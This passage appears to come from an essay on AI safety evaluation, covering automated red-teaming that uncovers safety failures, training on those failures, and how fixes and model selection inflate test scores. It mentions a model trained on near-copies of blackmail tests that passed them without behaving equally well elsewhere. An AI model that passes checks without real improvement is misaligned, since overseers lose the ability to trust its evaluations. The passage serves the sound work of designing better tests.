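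For one Llama 2 model, this method found more than 18 times as many safety failures as earlier methods. Models trained on the resulting data did better in safety, honesty and maths than models trained on human-written data or ordinary model-written data. In the honesty test, one model's calibration score, which measures how well its confidence matches its accuracy, improved by 8.84% over training on a limited set of human data. The experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

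This is good evidence that training on discovered failures can improve behaviour beyond the requests that exposed them, but weaker evidence about unknown gaps. The proposer learned from a starting set for each task, and its reward depended on a check that could recognize a failure. As in the self-play methods, it also had an incentive to repeat whatever had worked. The requests reportedly stayed diverse, but they may still all have been similar to those in the starting set.

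### How a repair uses up its test

Once the gap for shared accounts has been filled, a test with shared accounts no longer shows how the model behaves in a kind of situation that its training left out. A perfect score then shows that the model behaves well with shared accounts, but it is very weak evidence about gaps that nobody has found. Training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of Anthropic's blackmail tests had this weakness, since it made the model pass the tests without making it behave equally well elsewhere.

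Holding back some scenarios for testing helps, but the developer should divide them by kind rather than at random. A random split would put one couple's party in the training data and another couple's party in the test. It would be better to train on couples and flatmates and test on business partners.

Checks for leaked test data catch copied text but would miss a test scenario that has been rewritten. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* lists such checks among the usual steps in preparing training data, and the *Thomson* team removed documents that shared a run of 13 words with a test. If a test scenario about a surprise party were rewritten as one about a surprise retirement dinner, the two might share no more than three words in a row, so a check like this would miss it.

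A test can also become less reliable when a developer uses it to choose between models, even if no model is trained on it. Suppose ten versions of a repair are equally good, and each would mislead someone in 10% of situations like those in the test. On a test with 100 scenarios, some versions will do better than others by chance, and the best of the ten will typically fail only about 5%. If the developer releases that version and reports its test result, the reported failure rate will be about half the true rate.

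This objection applies to *Thomson*, in which Chen and colleagues compared 32 combinations of training settings, chose their final models partly by their scores on the test of contested topics, and reported results from the same test. Lucky scores might account for a few points but not for a gain of about 75, so the improvement is surely real. A reported drop in failure rate from 3% to 1% would deserve much more suspicion.

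It is safest to take the training scenarios and the final test from different sources. A developer could train on scenarios from its own generator and from court records, and have outside testers write the final test without seeing either. Each repair would then need a new final test, which is expensive because people who can think of situations that a model and its developers have missed are hard to find. The old tests are still worth running after every later round of training, to check whether a closed gap has reopened.
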